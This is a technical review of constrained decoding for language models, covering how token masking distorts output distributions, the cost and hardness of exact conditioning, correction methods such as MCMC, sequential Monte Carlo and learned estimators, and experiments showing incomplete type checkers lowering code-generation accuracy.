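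The masked texts show how the damage happens. One set of instructions calls the tie a "necktube", presumably because the model had begun to write "necktie" and could not use the next letter. Others drop letters from words or replace them with Cyrillic lookalikes. These all pass the checker because the rule only forbids a character. The sample is small, but the difference is large and the misspellings are obvious.

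Direct measurements of the distance between masking and the conditioned distribution vary widely. Özgü and colleagues found KL divergences from 0.006 to 0.522 on 14 bit-manipulation grammars and from 0.060 to 0.418 on four database queries. They measured the divergence from the conditioned distribution to masking, and the five-bit example gives 0.469 in that direction. Their figures may well be too low, because they compared only valid outputs that appeared in 1,000 unconstrained samples. An output like "matrix_power", which the model hardly ever produces without constraints, would probably be missing from those samples.

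For JSON rules with between 3 and 24 valid strings, Nie and colleagues report total variation distances of 0.174 to 0.681 between the masked and conditioned distributions with Qwen3-8B. For balanced brackets the distance was 0.996, close to the maximum of 1. But when they repeated the test, the conditioned distribution consisted almost entirely of the empty string, which is valid but useless. Masking's distortion was therefore arguably an improvement for anyone who wanted brackets.

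### When masking is harmless

Masking does little damage when the model would nearly always comply anyway. It changes a text only if the model would otherwise have chosen a blocked token, and with an exact checker this happens in a fraction 1 − Z of outputs. Melcer and colleagues saw this when they blocked calls to non-existent functions in BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks. For the larger of their two models, the success rate on the first attempt was 30.6% without constraints, 30.8% with masking and 31.6% with their method. On the fifth of tasks where the methods' outputs differed, the rates were 21.4%, 22.1% and 25.9%, so the distortion still mattered where the checker blocked tokens.

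Masking is also harmless when every allowed token is equally likely to lead to a valid end. Alpay and Senturk, as well as Nie and colleagues, prove that masking matches the conditioned distribution at a given step if and only if h is the same for all allowed tokens. When h differs, Alpay and Senturk show that the KL divergence masking adds at that step is at most the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest h among the allowed tokens. In the five-bit example, this ratio is 16, so the limit is 2.77 nats, well above the actual 0.754.

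Masking can therefore cause no distortion even when a rule is very hard to satisfy. In one of Melcer and colleagues' simulations, a model wrote three letters, each A, B or C with equal probability, and the rule allowed only AAA and BAA. An unconstrained text had a 2 in 27 chance of being valid. The chance of a valid ending was the same, 1/9, after either permitted first letter, and the measured divergence between the masked and conditioned distributions was zero.

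## The computing time needed to stay close to the model

Masking is fast, but it distorts the model's distribution whenever some allowed tokens are more likely than others to lead to a valid ending. Rejection sampling avoids this distortion by discarding every output that breaks the rule. It needs 1/Z draws on average, where Z is the probability that an output satisfies the rule. In an experiment with 30-token texts, requiring the word "amazing" gave Z = 0.0023, so each valid text takes an average of 435 draws, or about 13,000 generated tokens. The number of draws varies widely, and about one request in twenty needs more than 1,300.

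The computing time grows exponentially with the size of the change that the rule requires. Since the smallest possible KL divergence is −ln Z, the expected number of draws is e raised to that divergence. Each additional nat multiplies the number of draws by about 2.7, and a rule that requires a change of 20 nats would take about 485 million draws. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives the same relation for the choice of a single token.

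Acceptance rates can be this low for real formats. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to write test scripts for the database program SQLite. The grammar imposed requirements that the general prompt left out, such as a particular timeout line, and only 2 of 500 unconstrained outputs were valid. Adding the requirements to the prompt would presumably raise the rate, but it would also change the model's output distribution.

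Checking unfinished text can save nearly all of this work. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, consider a model that writes D random bits and a rule that accepts only the string of all zeros. Rejection sampling calls the model D × 2ᴰ times on average. A program that checks each bit as the model writes it, and redraws only that bit if it is wrong, averages 2D calls. For 30 bits, that is 60 calls instead of about 32 billion.

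The saving applies to validity and not to closeness, because redrawing one bit at a time produces the same distribution as masking.

### Why no fast method works for every rule

Complexity theory sets limits on how fast any method can be. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a program can check in polynomial time. Most researchers believe P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

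Kim and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, there is a base model and a rule, both quick to compute, for which no quick token-by-token model has the conditioned distribution. In their proof, the base model writes a logic puzzle followed by a proposed answer:

x1 or not x2 or x3; not x1 or not x3 # 1 1 0

The text before the # sign lists two conditions, and the digits after it propose that x1 and x2 are true and x3 is false. This answer satisfies both conditions, so the output is valid. Checking an answer is easy, but deciding whether a long puzzle of this kind has any answer is among the hardest problems in NP. The conditioned distribution contains only puzzles with correct answers. If a token-by-token model could reproduce this distribution in polynomial time, one could feed it any puzzle as the opening and multiply the probabilities it assigns to the puzzle's tokens. The product would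 be positive exactly when the puzzle has a solution. This test would run in polynomial time, so P would equal NP.

This argument depends only on which outputs are possible, not on how probable they are, so it also rules out a quick and exact masking checker for the same rule. Such a checker would have to determine whether the puzzle written so far has a solution. A hard guarantee alone is still easy, since a program can print the same solved puzzle every time.

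Even when a rule only fixes the output's length, the total probability of the outputs that satisfy it, Z, can be hard to compute exactly. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) shows this by building a fixed puzzle into the model. The model writes m random bits as an answer, then stops if the answer is correct or adds one more symbol before stopping if it is not. The shorter outputs are therefore exactly the correct answers. If the rule requires the shorter length, Z is the number of correct answers divided by 2ᵐ. For the puzzle "x1 or x2", three of the four possible answers are correct, so Z is 3/4. Computing Z exactly thus amounts to counting the puzzle's solutions, which is #P-hard. #P is the class of problems that ask how many solutions there are, and counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists.

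The result also applies to verse lines with an exact number of syllables and to filling a gap before a fixed ending. Pachet and Roy suggest a link to language models' familiar error of missing a metre by one syllable, but the theorem doesn't establish one, since it is about models designed to be difficult.

The theorem also doesn't rule out rejection sampling, which never computes Z. If three quarters of all outputs have the right length, a program needs 1.33 draws on average to get an exact sample, and it doesn't have to know Z. The hardness matters when valid outputs are rare. Settling for the single most probable output doesn't avoid the problem either, because Pachet and Roy prove that finding it is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

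Botta and colleagues consider an easier task, producing any one valid output that the model can generate, and show that this can also be intractable without a checker of partial outputs. In one construction, valid strings have D bits and an even number of ones. The model writes D − 1 random bits and then chooses the last bit to make the number of ones odd, unless the earlier bits match a secret string. Only querying the model with the secret string reveals it, so a program has to try strings one after another. The expected number of tries grows in proportion to 2ᴰ⁻¹, which is about a billion for 31 bits.

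Another construction needs no secret. Each bit records whether an item of known weight is packed, and the rule requires the packed items to have a certain total weight. A finished string can be checked by adding up the weights, but finding a valid one is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. A perfect checker of partial strings would reduce the work to at most two queries per bit, but it would have to determine whether the remaining items can make up the missing weight, which is the knapsack problem again.

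Ordinary formats are much easier to check. Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026) note in *GrammarRL* that a checker can find the allowed next tokens in polynomial time for context-free grammars, which describe JSON and most programming languages. For the simpler grammars that compilers typically use, the time is proportional to the length of the text. Ensuring valid output in these formats therefore takes little computing time, and the hard part is staying close to the model.

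These theorems are all worst-case results, so they show that some combinations of model and rule are hard, but a given chatbot with a given JSON schema may not be. For a rule as simple as a ban on one word, Kim and colleagues have no proof of hardness and say only that they know of no method. They do explain the difficulty. A model that must avoid "malaria" should become less likely to begin a sentence about mosquitoes raising the risk of something. To make that adjustment exactly, a program needs the probability of the banned word after every possible opening.

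### Cases with a fast exact solution

A rule that fixes only the opening of a text is easy to enforce. The program inserts the required words and lets the model continue, and the result follows the conditioned distribution exactly.

Exact conditioning is also practical when the model has a bounded memory and a simple automaton can check the rule. An n-gram model, for example, predicts each word from only the last few. The chance of a valid ending, h, depends on those few words, the automaton's state and the remaining length. A program can fill in a table of h by working backwards from the end of the text, then use it to correct the probabilities at each step exactly. In the spending-limit example, where a model writes 30 independent bits and at most 15 may be ones, h depends only on the position and the number of ones so far. The table therefore needs only a few hundred entries to cover about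 a billion possible strings.

Modern language models take the whole preceding text into account, so two different openings rarely lead to the same predictions, and no such table exists. Pachet and Roy stress that a simple rule does not ensure tractable computation. Requiring an exact length is easy for an n-gram model but can be intractable for a general one.

### Training a better starting model

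If the base model rarely satisfies a rule, one can train a second model that satisfies it often and apply rejection sampling to that model's outputs. Kim and colleagues call this approach GUARD. The rejection step makes the guarantee hard regardless of how well the training went. But because the accepted texts come from a different model, they no longer follow the base model's conditioned distribution exactly.

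Let r be the trained model, Zᵣ its acceptance rate, and gᵣ the distribution of its accepted outputs. The identity that gave the smallest change a guarantee requires also holds with r in place of the base model. Applied to g, the base model's conditioned distribution, it becomes

KL(g, r) = KL(g, gᵣ) − ln Zᵣ

The left side is the distance that training is meant to reduce. On the right, KL(g, gᵣ) is the distortion that remains in the accepted texts, and −ln Zᵣ is the logarithm of the average number of draws needed to get an accepted text. Neither term can be negative, so neither can exceed the left side. Training that brings r closer to g therefore limits both the distortion and the average number of draws.

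For the "amazing" rule, the untrained base model has no distortion and a rejection cost of 6.07 nats. The best training method raised the acceptance rate from 0.0023 to 0.416, which reduced the average number of draws per accepted text from 435 to 2.4. The rejection cost fell to 0.88 nats, but the accepted texts now had a distortion of 0.633 nats. In the other experiment, on happy endings for gloomy stories, the acceptance rate rose from 0.005 to 0.306, which reduced the average number of draws from 200 to 3.3.

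Kim and colleagues compared several ways of obtaining r. Adding an instruction to the prompt needs no training and raised acceptance considerably, but the accepted texts lay far from the target. Fine-tuning on valid outputs of the base model soon stopped improving r, because 800,000 draws yield only about 1,840 valid texts. The best method samples from r itself during training, so valid texts become more common as r improves. It weights each valid text by the ratio of its probability under the base model to its probability under r, which corrects for texts that r produces too often. Training begins with texts from the prompted model to avoid a slow start.

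The trained model kept most of the variety that prompting lost. The table shows how much samples from the same method overlap in five-token sequences and how similar they are in meaning. Lower numbers mean more variety.

| Source of valid texts | Overlap, "amazing" | Similarity, "amazing" | Overlap, happy endings | Similarity, happy endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.032 | 0.365 | 0.337 | 0.876 |
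| GUARD | 0.040 | 0.372 | 0.344 | 0.868 |
| Prompted model | 0.156 | 0.488 | 0.554 | 0.956 |

Prompted texts tended to use "amazing" near the beginning, and prompted stories turned cheerful abruptly. In GUARD's texts, the word was spread about as evenly as in the base model's.

For comparison, Kim and colleagues tried a program that never rejects a text and so needs no extra draws. It lets the model write 29 tokens and, if "amazing" has not appeared, forces it as the thirtieth. More than 99% of the texts then end with the forced word, while texts that use it naturally keep their original low probability. The KL divergence from the conditioned distribution to this program's distribution is 6.06 nats, almost the same as the divergence to the unconstrained base model, so the output is hardly any closer to the texts one wanted.

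GUARD's training used 800,000 draws, which would have produced about 1,840 exact samples by plain rejection. A developer who needs fewer texts than that under one rule is better off without training. Both experiments used small models and short texts, so it is unclear how well the method would work for long documents.

A developer who has trained r can reduce the remaining distortion by also rejecting valid texts that r produces too often. Kim and colleagues tested this with a deliberately weak r and measured distortion only by the position of "amazing" in the text. Halving the distortion took 1.36 times as much computing as plain rejection from r, and reducing it to a tenth took almost 10 times as much.

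### Correcting masked texts by resampling

Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC, starts from a valid text and improves it by trial and error. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, the starting text comes from masking. At each step, the program cuts the text at some point, uses masking to write a new ending, and then either adopts the new text or keeps the old one. It adopts the new text with probability

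min( 1, [base(new) × q(old | new)] / [base(old) × q(new | old)] )

where q(new | old) is the probability of proposing the new text when the program holds the old one. The formula favours texts that are probable under the base model and penalizes those that masking proposes too often. Z would appear in both halves of the fraction and cancels out, so the program never has to compute it.

In the five-bit example, masking gives the string 00000 a probability of 1/2 instead of the correct 1/17 (0.059). If every proposal rewrites the whole string, the program always accepts a proposed move away from 00000 and accepts a proposed move back one time in sixteen. The probability of 00000 falls to 0.27 after one step, 0.10 after three and 0.07 after five.

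The program can stop at any time and return a valid text. As the number of steps grows, the distribution converges to the conditioned one without moving away from it, provided the program sometimes rewrites the text from the beginning. The number of steps needed has to be found by experiment. On a set of bit-manipulation problems with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ten steps reduced the measured KL divergence by a factor of 2.1 to 5.1 compared with masking. The version that always rewrote from the beginning did best. Ten steps require up to ten additional generations per text. These divergences were measured from the samples to the model, so they are not comparable with GUARD's.

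The same method also proved useful in software testing. Fuzzing looks for bugs by running a program on many altered inputs, and it works better when the starting inputs are varied. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* generated 100 starting inputs per method and ran the fuzzer on SQLite for an hour. The fuzzer reached 28.3% of the program's branches with inputs generated by masking and 33.7% with inputs from the best MCMC version. Among the three MCMC versions, the one closest to the conditioned distribution had the lowest coverage and the one furthest from it had the highest. The differences were small, but they suggest that inputs closer to that distribution are not always more useful.

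Kim and colleagues rated MCMC less favorably. In their test with the weak r, a Markov chain needed 10 times the computing of plain rejection to halve the distortion and 50 times to reduce it to a tenth. The two assessments are compatible because a step takes much less computing when masking can supply a valid proposal than when the program has to find one by rejection.

Sequential Monte Carlo makes its corrections during generation. At each step, masking divides the probabilities of the allowed tokens by their total, A. Multiplying a text's masked probability by all its A values therefore gives its probability under the base model. The program writes several texts in parallel, weights each by the product of its A values so far, and from time to time drops texts with low weights and copies those with high ones. Lipkin and colleagues give the example of a rule that no word may exceed five letters.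 After writing "fixed mortg", a model has almost no sensible way to continue within the rule, so A is tiny and the program will probably drop that text.

The weights are correct on average however many texts are generated in parallel, but a text picked from a small set is still biased towards what masking tends to produce. This bias disappears only as the number of texts grows, which also removes the saving in time.

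Computing A normally requires checking every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000, at every step. Fast libraries make this practical for grammars, but checking every token can be far too slow with an arbitrary checker, such as one that has to run a program. Lipkin and colleagues instead draw a token, check it, and remove it from the vocabulary if it fails, repeating until a token passes. The accepted token has the same distribution as under masking, and the method usually needs far fewer checks.

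This procedure does not reveal A, but A can be estimated by continuing until a second token passes. The estimate is

(1 − ψ) / (n + 1)

where ψ is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first success and n is the number rejected altogether. Suppose that one forbidden token has probability 0.6 and one allowed token has 0.4, so A is 0.4. The estimate is then 0.2 with probability 0.6, 0.5 with probability 0.24, and 1 with probability 0.16. Individual estimates are poor, but their average is exactly 0.4, which is what sequential Monte Carlo requires.

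The computing time depends mainly on invalid tokens that are about as probable as all the valid tokens combined. A model that follows the rule well puts little probability on such tokens, so the method is faster with better models. Lipkin and colleagues report gains in both speed and accuracy over existing methods on tasks including database queries, molecule design and JSON.

### Estimating the chance of a valid ending

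Other methods estimate h directly and use the estimate in place of the exact value when they reweight the allowed tokens.

Grammar-aligned decoding, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns h from its own earlier outputs. Their algorithm, ASAp, starts out like masking, with h set to 1 for every allowed token. Whenever the checker blocks a token, the algorithm records the lost probability and lowers h for the text that led there. In the five-bit example, a single draw of 00000 would show that only 1/16 of the continuations after an initial zero are valid. A real vocabulary has far too many openings to learn about this quickly. ASAp eventually converges to the conditioned distribution, but according to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, it can take thousands of samples to start converging and may get worse along the way. After 100 samples on the SQLite task,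 its output was further from the target than masking's.

Özgü and colleagues learn the correction in advance. For each grammar, their method, SHIM, draws 1,000 unconstrained outputs from the model and labels each token by whether the finished output was valid. A small statistical model then learns to predict this label from the parser state, the lexer state and the candidate token. Fitting it takes at most five minutes. During generation, the program multiplies the probabilities of the allowed tokens by these predictions. The guarantee still holds because blocked tokens remain blocked.

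The table gives averages over 14 grammars for bit manipulation, with Mistral-7B as the base model. The KL divergence is measured from the conditioned distribution. ASAp's running time limited it to 100 samples per grammar.

| Method | Average KL divergence, nats | Average seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
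| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| SHIM, candidate token only | 0.129 | 2.45 |

SHIM removed more than three quarters of masking's distortion with almost no extra computing time. Its logistic regression version was faster than masking, probably because it avoided openings that lead to needlessly long outputs. In a smaller comparison, MCMC took 2.4 to 20 times as long as SHIM per valid output. On a full grammar for database queries, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce one output, while SHIM took three to four seconds.

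No theorem limits how far SHIM's output can be from the conditioned distribution. The correction treats two texts alike if they leave the parser and lexer in the same state, even when the language model would continue them very differently. On one of the four database queries Özgü and colleagues tried, plain masking was closer to the target than SHIM. Valid training examples could also be scarce for demanding rules. At an acceptance rate of 0.0023, 1,000 outputs would contain two or three valid ones, hardly enough to learn from.

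Another approach is to train a hidden Markov model to imitate the language model, because h is easy to compute for models with bounded memory. A hidden Markov model is always in one of a fixed number of hidden states, and its current state determines the probabilities of the next token and the next state. The language model still proposes the tokens, and the hidden Markov model only supplies estimates of h.

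Ctrl-G, an earlier system of this type, computes the hidden Markov model's h exactly, but it needs the rule written as a deterministic automaton, a machine that is in exactly one state after each token. Some simple rules require enormous deterministic automata. To check that the twentieth token from the end is a certain keyword, a deterministic automaton needs about a million states, while a nondeterministic one, which can be in several states at once, needs about 20. NFA-LM, the system in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, uses nondeterministic automata. Exact counting is #P-complete for these automata, so NFA-LM estimates h from sampled endings.

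NFA-LM has a proven error limit. With a chosen confidence, the total variation distance between its output and that of exact calculation with the same hidden Markov model is at most n × ε, where n is the length in tokens and ε is a chosen tolerance. The experiments used ε = 0.1 and texts of up to 64 tokens, so the limit for the longest texts is 6.4, which is no restriction because total variation never exceeds 1. The actual errors were far smaller. In the 232 cases where exact calculation was feasible, the largest relative error in h was about 0.3%. A more serious problem is that the theorem does not cover the difference between the hidden Markov model and the language model, so it gives no limit on the distance from the conditioned distribution.

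The tests asked for sentences that use given words and obey a further rule about where or how often those words occur. Another language model graded the valid outputs from 1 to 4. These are the results with Gemma-4-E2B, a small Google model, and a time limit of 256 seconds:

| Method | Valid outputs out of 500 | Average seconds | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 227 | 1.0 | 2.70 |
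| Masking | 500 | 2.5 | 1.84 |
| Ctrl-G | 217 | 155.6 | 2.71 |
| NFA-LM | 500 | 28.5 | 2.48 |

The grades for Ctrl-G and the unconstrained model cover fewer than half the cases, and Ctrl-G mostly failed on the larger automata, so its lead over NFA-LM may partly reflect easier tasks. The comparison between masking and NFA-LM is fairer because both completed all 500 cases. NFA-LM scored 0.64 points higher than masking and took 11 times as long.

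One example shows how masking lost points. The rule required a keyword, such as "uses", on both sides of the word "and". Under masking, the model wrote a good sentence about an actress curling her hair, then repeated the word "end" dozens of times and added "and uses" just before the length limit. With NFA-LM, it wrote a shorter sentence in which the actress curls her hair for a role and then "uses the style in the film".

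### Retraining the model instead

All of these methods are meant to reproduce what the base model would have written under the rule. Tuccio and colleagues instead change the model so that it writes better under masking. Their method, GrammarRL, trains the model without correct answers. For each training input, the program generates three masked outputs at random and adds one from beam search, a procedure that keeps several partial texts and returns the most probable result. The original model, which stays fixed, scores each output by its probability given the input and by the probability of reconstructing the input from it. Training then makes outputs with above-average scores more likely. Afterwards, the program uses greedy masking, which always takes the most probable allowed token, so generation takes no more computing time than before.

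Tuccio and colleagues tested GrammarRL on translating English into glosses (written labels for signs), classifying scientific abstracts by topic, and finding names in news text. Scores run from 0 to 1, and all results use masking.

| Task | Model size | Original, greedy | Original, beam search | GrammarRL, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign glosses | 1 billion | 0.342 | 0.390 | 0.570 |
| Sign glosses | 8 billion | 0.611 | 0.632 | 0.754 |
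| Topics | 1 billion | 0.384 | 0.385 | 0.394 |
| Topics | 8 billion | 0.478 | 0.512 | 0.560 |
| Names | 1 billion | 0.435 | 0.590 | 0.578 |
| Names | 8 billion | 0.752 | 0.857 | 0.787 |

Retraining helped in every case, although beam search with the original model was better at finding names. GrammarRL had mixed results against sampling methods that generate ten times as much text. On sign glosses, GrammarRL scored 0.554 and sequential Monte Carlo scored 0.236, lower than the original model. On topics, weighted sampling scored 0.442 and GrammarRL scored 0.400. The sampling methods also used scores for faithfulness to the input, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of staying close to the original model.

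Both scores were necessary. When Tuccio and colleagues trained the smallest model only to produce outputs that were probable under the original, its topic score fell from 0.384 to 0.288. Training for probability alone tends to favour generic outputs that leave out information from the input. The conditioned distribution has less of this problem because it keeps less probable outputs in proportion to their original probability.

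GrammarRL does not try to preserve the base model's distribution, and its tests measure accuracy but not variety. It suits tasks with one right answer better than tasks that need many different outputs. It also trains the model for one grammar, so a developer who changes the grammar has to retrain it.

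## Checkers that reject good answers

The calculations so far assume that the checker applies the rule correctly. A checker that doesn't can reduce quality far more than the rule itself requires, as the naive JSON checker did by blocking valid tokens. Correct checkers are much harder to build for programming languages than for JSON, and they are impossible to build for rules about what a program does.

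### Soundness and completeness

A checker is sound if every output it allows is good, and complete if it allows every good output. Suppose the rule bans the word "bad" in any capitalization. A checker that blocks those three letters wherever they appear together is sound but incomplete, because it also rejects "badge". A checker that blocks only the lower-case word is complete but unsound, because it allows "BAD".

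A hard guarantee requires only that the checker be sound, meaning that it never accepts a bad output. Even a checker that rejects everything is sound. A sound checker that is incomplete still upholds the guarantee, but it rejects some good outputs.

How much this matters depends on the model. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* distinguishes three sets of programs: those the model is reasonably likely to write, those the user wants, and those the checker allows. Incompleteness does harm when the model is likely to write wanted programs that the checker rejects. For example, a checker that supports only Java 8 is incomplete for Java 25, but this does no harm if the model was trained only on Java 8 code. The paper defines alignment as the share of programs in any of the three sets that belong to all three. Its experiments use a simpler measure, the share of the model's programs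 that the checker accepts.

### Type-constrained code generation

TypeScript is a version of JavaScript in which values have types, such as number or text, and the compiler rejects programs that mix them up. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) found that on average 94% of the compilation errors in model-written TypeScript were type errors and 6% were syntax errors, so a grammar catches few of these errors.

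Their checker keeps track of types while the model writes. Suppose the model has written "parseInt(num", where "num" is a number and "parseInt" takes text. Closing the bracket now would be grammatical but would cause a type error. The checker searches for operations that turn a number into text and finds ".toString()", so it allows a full stop and blocks the bracket. The checker is incomplete, meaning that it can reject valid programs, because its search skips very complicated types to make sure that it ends, and because it lacks some ordinary features of the language, including user-defined types and forward references (calls to a function defined later in the program).

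*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* tested this checker on six models with 2 to 34 billion parameters. Each model attempted each of the 159 HumanEval problems ten times at each of three temperatures, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours probable tokens. Two of the models also attempted the 390 MBPP problems. The tests produced about 104,000 programs, each with a limit of 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens. The table gives the results at the lowest temperature, 0.1. A program counts as correct if it passes all of a problem's tests.

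| Model and benchmark | Correct, unconstrained | Correct, constrained | Compiles, unconstrained | Compiles, constrained | Hit a limit, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, HumanEval | 35.7% | 32.0% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 6.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, HumanEval | 58.4% | 50.5% | 92.6% | 92.7% | 7.6% |
| Gemma-2-27B, HumanEval | 70.4% | 67.6% | 98.3% | 94.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, HumanEval | 82.3% | 72.3% | 98.1% | 90.9% | 3.5% |
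| DeepSeek Coder 33B, HumanEval | 74.8% | 68.0% | 98.3% | 95.6% | 6.0% |
| CodeLlama 34B, HumanEval | 50.3% | 46.5% | 92.6% | 94.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, MBPP | 50.4% | 44.9% | 87.1% | 86.0% | 9.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, MBPP | 79.5% | 70.1% | 96.4% | 87.5% | 4.8% |

The constrained models scored lower in all 24 comparisons across all temperatures, and the difference was statistically significant in 22. Unconstrained programs almost never hit a limit.

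Requiring programs to compile cannot explain these losses. Without constraints, 98.1% of Qwen-2.5-32B's HumanEval programs compiled, so exact enforcement could have changed its score by at most 1.9 points. Any change would have been an increase, because programs that don't compile fail the tests anyway, so the ten-point drop must come from the checker.

In one HumanEval problem, the task is to count the even and odd palindromes up to a given number. Without constraints, the model wrote the counting function first, called a helper named "isPalindrome", and defined the helper underneath. TypeScript allows this, but during constrained generation the checker didn't recognize the name and blocked it. The model had already written "is", so it continued with "isNaN", a built-in function that tests for something else. It then defined a helper called "isN" that the program never used. The result compiled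 but was wrong. In other runs the model repeated itself until it hit a limit. Of 4,231 unconstrained HumanEval programs by Gemma-2-2B that compiled, the checker would have rejected 982, or 23%.

Forward references are difficult for a checker that works token by token, because the definition that justifies a call may come much later. According to the study, supporting them requires going back and rewriting when the definition never appears, and with enough rewriting the method becomes rejection sampling.

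The damage was concentrated in a minority of problems. At temperature 0.1, the model assigned significantly lower probability to constrained programs than to unconstrained ones on an average of 22% of problems. When Gemma-2-2B solved a HumanEval problem both with and without constraints, its programs were about equally probable either way.

Some of the loss probably comes from masking rather than from the checker's incompleteness. Rejection sampling would avoid dead ends like "isNaN", and about 72% of the unconstrained HumanEval programs passed the checker. But on 37 of the 159 problems, fewer than one in ten of Gemma-2-2B's programs passed, so resampling would be slow and might never succeed.

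The study also tried fine-tuning models to suit the checker. It trained Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-32B on problems where the checker had rejected more than 90% of programs, with a reward of 1 for each program the checker accepted and 0 otherwise. Qwen's constrained score rose from 72.3% to 77.6% on HumanEval, against 82.0% without constraints, and from 70.1% to 76.3% on MBPP, against 80.1%. For Gemma-2-2B, the HumanEval gap closed mostly because the unconstrained score fell from 35.7% to 32.8%. That drop may have occurred because the reward did not depend on whether a program worked. The training problems came from the same benchmarks as the test, so the recovery could be smaller on new problems.

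### When the checker is complete

The same study used TOML, a simple configuration file format whose syntax is easy to check completely, to isolate the effect of completeness. The models wrote TOML documents for 100 specifications, first with a complete checker and then with versions that each forbade one feature. Every document can still be written without these features. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the reference.

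| Checker | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-32B | Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| Complete | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| Forbids comments | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| Forbids dotted keys | 48.8% | 41.3% | 63.0% |
| Forbids all optional spaces | 33.9% | 29.2% | 15.7% |
| Forbids the space before "=" | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |

The complete checker raised the smallest model's score by 54% in relative terms and the 32-billion-parameter model's by 2.5%. The largest model gained nothing because it already made almost no syntax errors. Forbidding a single optional space reduced the largest model's score by 97%, and nearly all of its runs hit a limit. Forbidding comments and dotted keys made no difference, presumably because the models rarely used them here. The harm therefore depends more on whether the model habitually writes what the checker forbids than on how much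 the checker forbids.

*BenchCLAMP* (Roy, Thomson and colleagues, 2022), an older paper on translating requests into formal commands, reports similar results. Its grammars covered the whole domain of each task, and constraints helped most of the fine-tuned models. With 500 training examples, the largest of these models improved from 43.5% to 48.7% on one set of requests to a digital assistant. With the full training data, the gain shrank to 0.4 points, and on another set of requests the constraint lowered the score by 0.7 points.

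Mündler and colleagues had reported gains in TypeScript with the same checker, models and benchmarks that later produced losses. In their tests, constraints raised Qwen-2.5-32B's HumanEval score from 79.6% to 81.8%. Across the six models, the average relative gain in correctness was 3.5% for writing new code and 37% for repairing code that didn't compile.

The two studies probably got different results because they applied the checker to different programs. Since their checker didn't cover all of TypeScript, Mündler and colleagues imitated one that did. They generated each program without constraints, kept it if it compiled, and used the checker only to regenerate the failures. The checker therefore couldn't reject a program that already compiled. Programs that don't compile always fail the tests, so replacing them couldn't lower the score. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*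 applied the checker to every program from the start.

For Qwen-2.5-32B, 15 of the 21 programs that compiled only after regeneration were also correct. The same procedure is sensible for developers with an incomplete checker. They can let the model write freely, run the real compiler, and regenerate only the failures under constraints. Some constrained programs still hit a limit, so a hard guarantee also needs a fallback.

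### Why no checker can decide what a program does

The gaps in the TypeScript checker are an engineering problem, since the TypeScript compiler already checks how finished programs are written. Users usually care more about how a program behaves, such as whether it sorts a list, and Rice's theorem applies to those questions. According to the University of Bristol lecture notes *Rice's theorem*, telling what a program does from its source code is "either trivial or impossible". The theorem covers every property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

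Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program squares its input. Take any program A and any input i, and write a new program T that first runs A on i, discards the result, and then returns the square of T's own input. If A stops on i, then T squares its input. If A runs forever, T never returns anything. The checker's verdict on T would therefore reveal whether A stops on i. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer that question in every case, so the checker cannot exist.

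A hard guarantee about behaviour needs a checker that always finishes and never allows a bad program. Such a checker must reject some good programs, because a perfect checker is impossible. It must reject infinitely many, because if it wrongly rejected only a finite number, adding a list of them to the checker would make it perfect. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove a version of Rice's theorem for program analysis and verification in *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*.

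Some useful rules are decidable despite the theorem. A checker can decide whether a program passes 100 given tests within five seconds each by running them, although this does not show how the program behaves on other inputs. A length limit also makes the number of possible programs finite, so a table with the right verdict for each program exists in principle, but the theorem rules out any general method for filling it in.

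### Programs delivered with a proof

One way around the theorem is to require the model to deliver a proof of correctness with the program. The checker then decides only whether the proof is valid. It can do this step by step because validity is a property of the text. The checker still rejects correct programs that come without a proof, and for properties such as squaring every input, any given proof system will fail to prove some correct programs. But a user needs only one good program for a task, so the model can choose one that it can prove correct.

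*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,006 competition problems for testing this approach in the programming language Rust. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) works through one of them, which is to write a function that reverses the digits of an integer and returns 0 if the result is too large for 32 bits.

The specification defines the right answer mathematically, with numbers of unlimited size, and requires the function's output to equal it for every permitted input. The program instead uses a loop that removes the last digit from one number, "cur", and appends it to another, "res", until "cur" is zero.

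The proof has to show that the loop gives the specified answer for every input. Its core is an invariant, a statement that stays true each time the loop repeats. In this case the invariant says that moving the remaining digits of "cur" onto "res" gives the right answer. For the input 123:

| Repetitions so far | cur | res | Result of moving the remaining digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 123 | 0 | 321 |
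| 1 | 12 | 3 | 321 |
| 2 | 1 | 32 | 321 |
| 3 | 0 | 321 | 321 |

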